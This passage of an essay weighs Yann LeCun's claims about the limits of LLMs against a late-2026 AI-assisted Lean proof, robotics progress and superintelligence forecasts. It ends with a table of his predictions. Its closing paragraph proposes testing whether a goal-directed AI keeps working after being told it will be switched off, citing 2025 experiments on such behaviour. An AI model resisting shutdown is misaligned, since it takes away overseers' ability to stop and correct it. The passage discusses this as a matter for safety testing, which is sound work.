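The result still came much sooner than experts expected. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested that people and AI might achieve it by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

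Alpöge's project is also evidence about AI systems' ability to code and to carry out long tasks. A programmer who wrote 100 lines of Lean every working day would need about 680 years to write 17 million. In July 2025, Summerfield and colleagues cited an estimate that the length of task AI systems can pursue alone was doubling every seven months. Alpöge was steering, so his project doesn't directly measure how long a system can work alone, but it is hard to see how he could have finished it with one that lost track of its work after an hour.

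### Cars and robots

LeCun mocked Elon Musk in a post two days after the announcement, responding to Musk's claim about superintelligence rather than to the proof. In the post, which NDTV prints, he repeated his comparison with a 17-year-old learner driver and added that Musk has billions of hours of training data. He set the standard at level-5 autonomous driving, in which a car can drive itself anywhere, in all conditions. He also wrote that robots cannot come close to what an eight-year-old does with no training, and called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence."

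LeCun's answer to Musk is fair, because a system that cannot load a dishwasher should not be called a superintelligence. One hostile reader replied that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. That reply supports LeCun's argument, because he says LLMs lack a child's years of watching and touching things.

The examples are less useful as evidence that LLMs in particular are a dead end. Self-driving cars learn mainly from video and other sensor data, so their slow progress shows how hard it is to learn to act in the physical world by any current method. LeCun's alternative has not produced a level-5 car or a competent household robot either.

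LeCun had already made an exception for mathematics and software in Seoul, less than six weeks before the proof appeared, so the proof did not refute him, although some of his critics thought it did. But the exception has become large. Developers can check proofs and programs automatically, so they can train models on them by trial and error. If this explains why LLMs do well in mathematics and software, the exception might grow to include every field in which a computer can check the answer.

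LeCun could add that the LLM did not produce the proof alone. It needed a mathematician, and it needed Lean to reject bad steps, which resembles the generating and picking that he calls a primitive form of search. This is a reasonable point about architecture, but if he counts every successful combination as something other than an LLM, no result could count against his view.

His wording varies too. He has said that there is no path to human-level intelligence through LLMs, but according to Observer's account of his talk in June 2026, he said better language models could be one path, though "kind of a slow way." Only the last phrase is a direct quote, and Observer's paraphrase of the rest may soften what he said. The difference would matter because people would need to prepare for human-level intelligence from LLMs even if it came slowly.

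Alex Turner, whose theorem supported Russell's side of the 2019 argument, told an NDTV conference in October that superintelligence might be 12 to 18 months away. He agreed with LeCun that models that are superhuman in some fields still struggle with things people find easy, but he drew a very different conclusion about how soon superintelligence might arrive.

| LeCun's claim | Evidence by November 2026 | What would decide it |
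|---|---|---|
| AI only reproduces what people already know | False in mathematics, which he excepts | Original work in a field where no program can check the answer |
| There will be no "country of geniuses in a data center" in 2027 | None yet | The end of 2027 |
| LLMs of the 2023 kind will have disappeared by June 2028 | Leading companies still build on LLMs | June 2028 |
| Useful household robots need world models | Nobody has a robot that matches a child | Such a robot, built either way |
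| LLMs will not lead to human-level AI | Strong results in some fields, weak ones in others | A human-level system built on LLMs would refute it |
| Objective-driven AI will stay within its guardrails | Nobody has built a complete system | Tests of one that has a reason to break them |

The last claim matters most for safety, and the experiments of 2025 suggest a way to test it. Once AMI Labs has a machine that plans towards goals, its engineers can give it an unfinished task, tell it that they are about to switch it off, and count how often it carries on. They would know that the machine had an objective because they would have written it.
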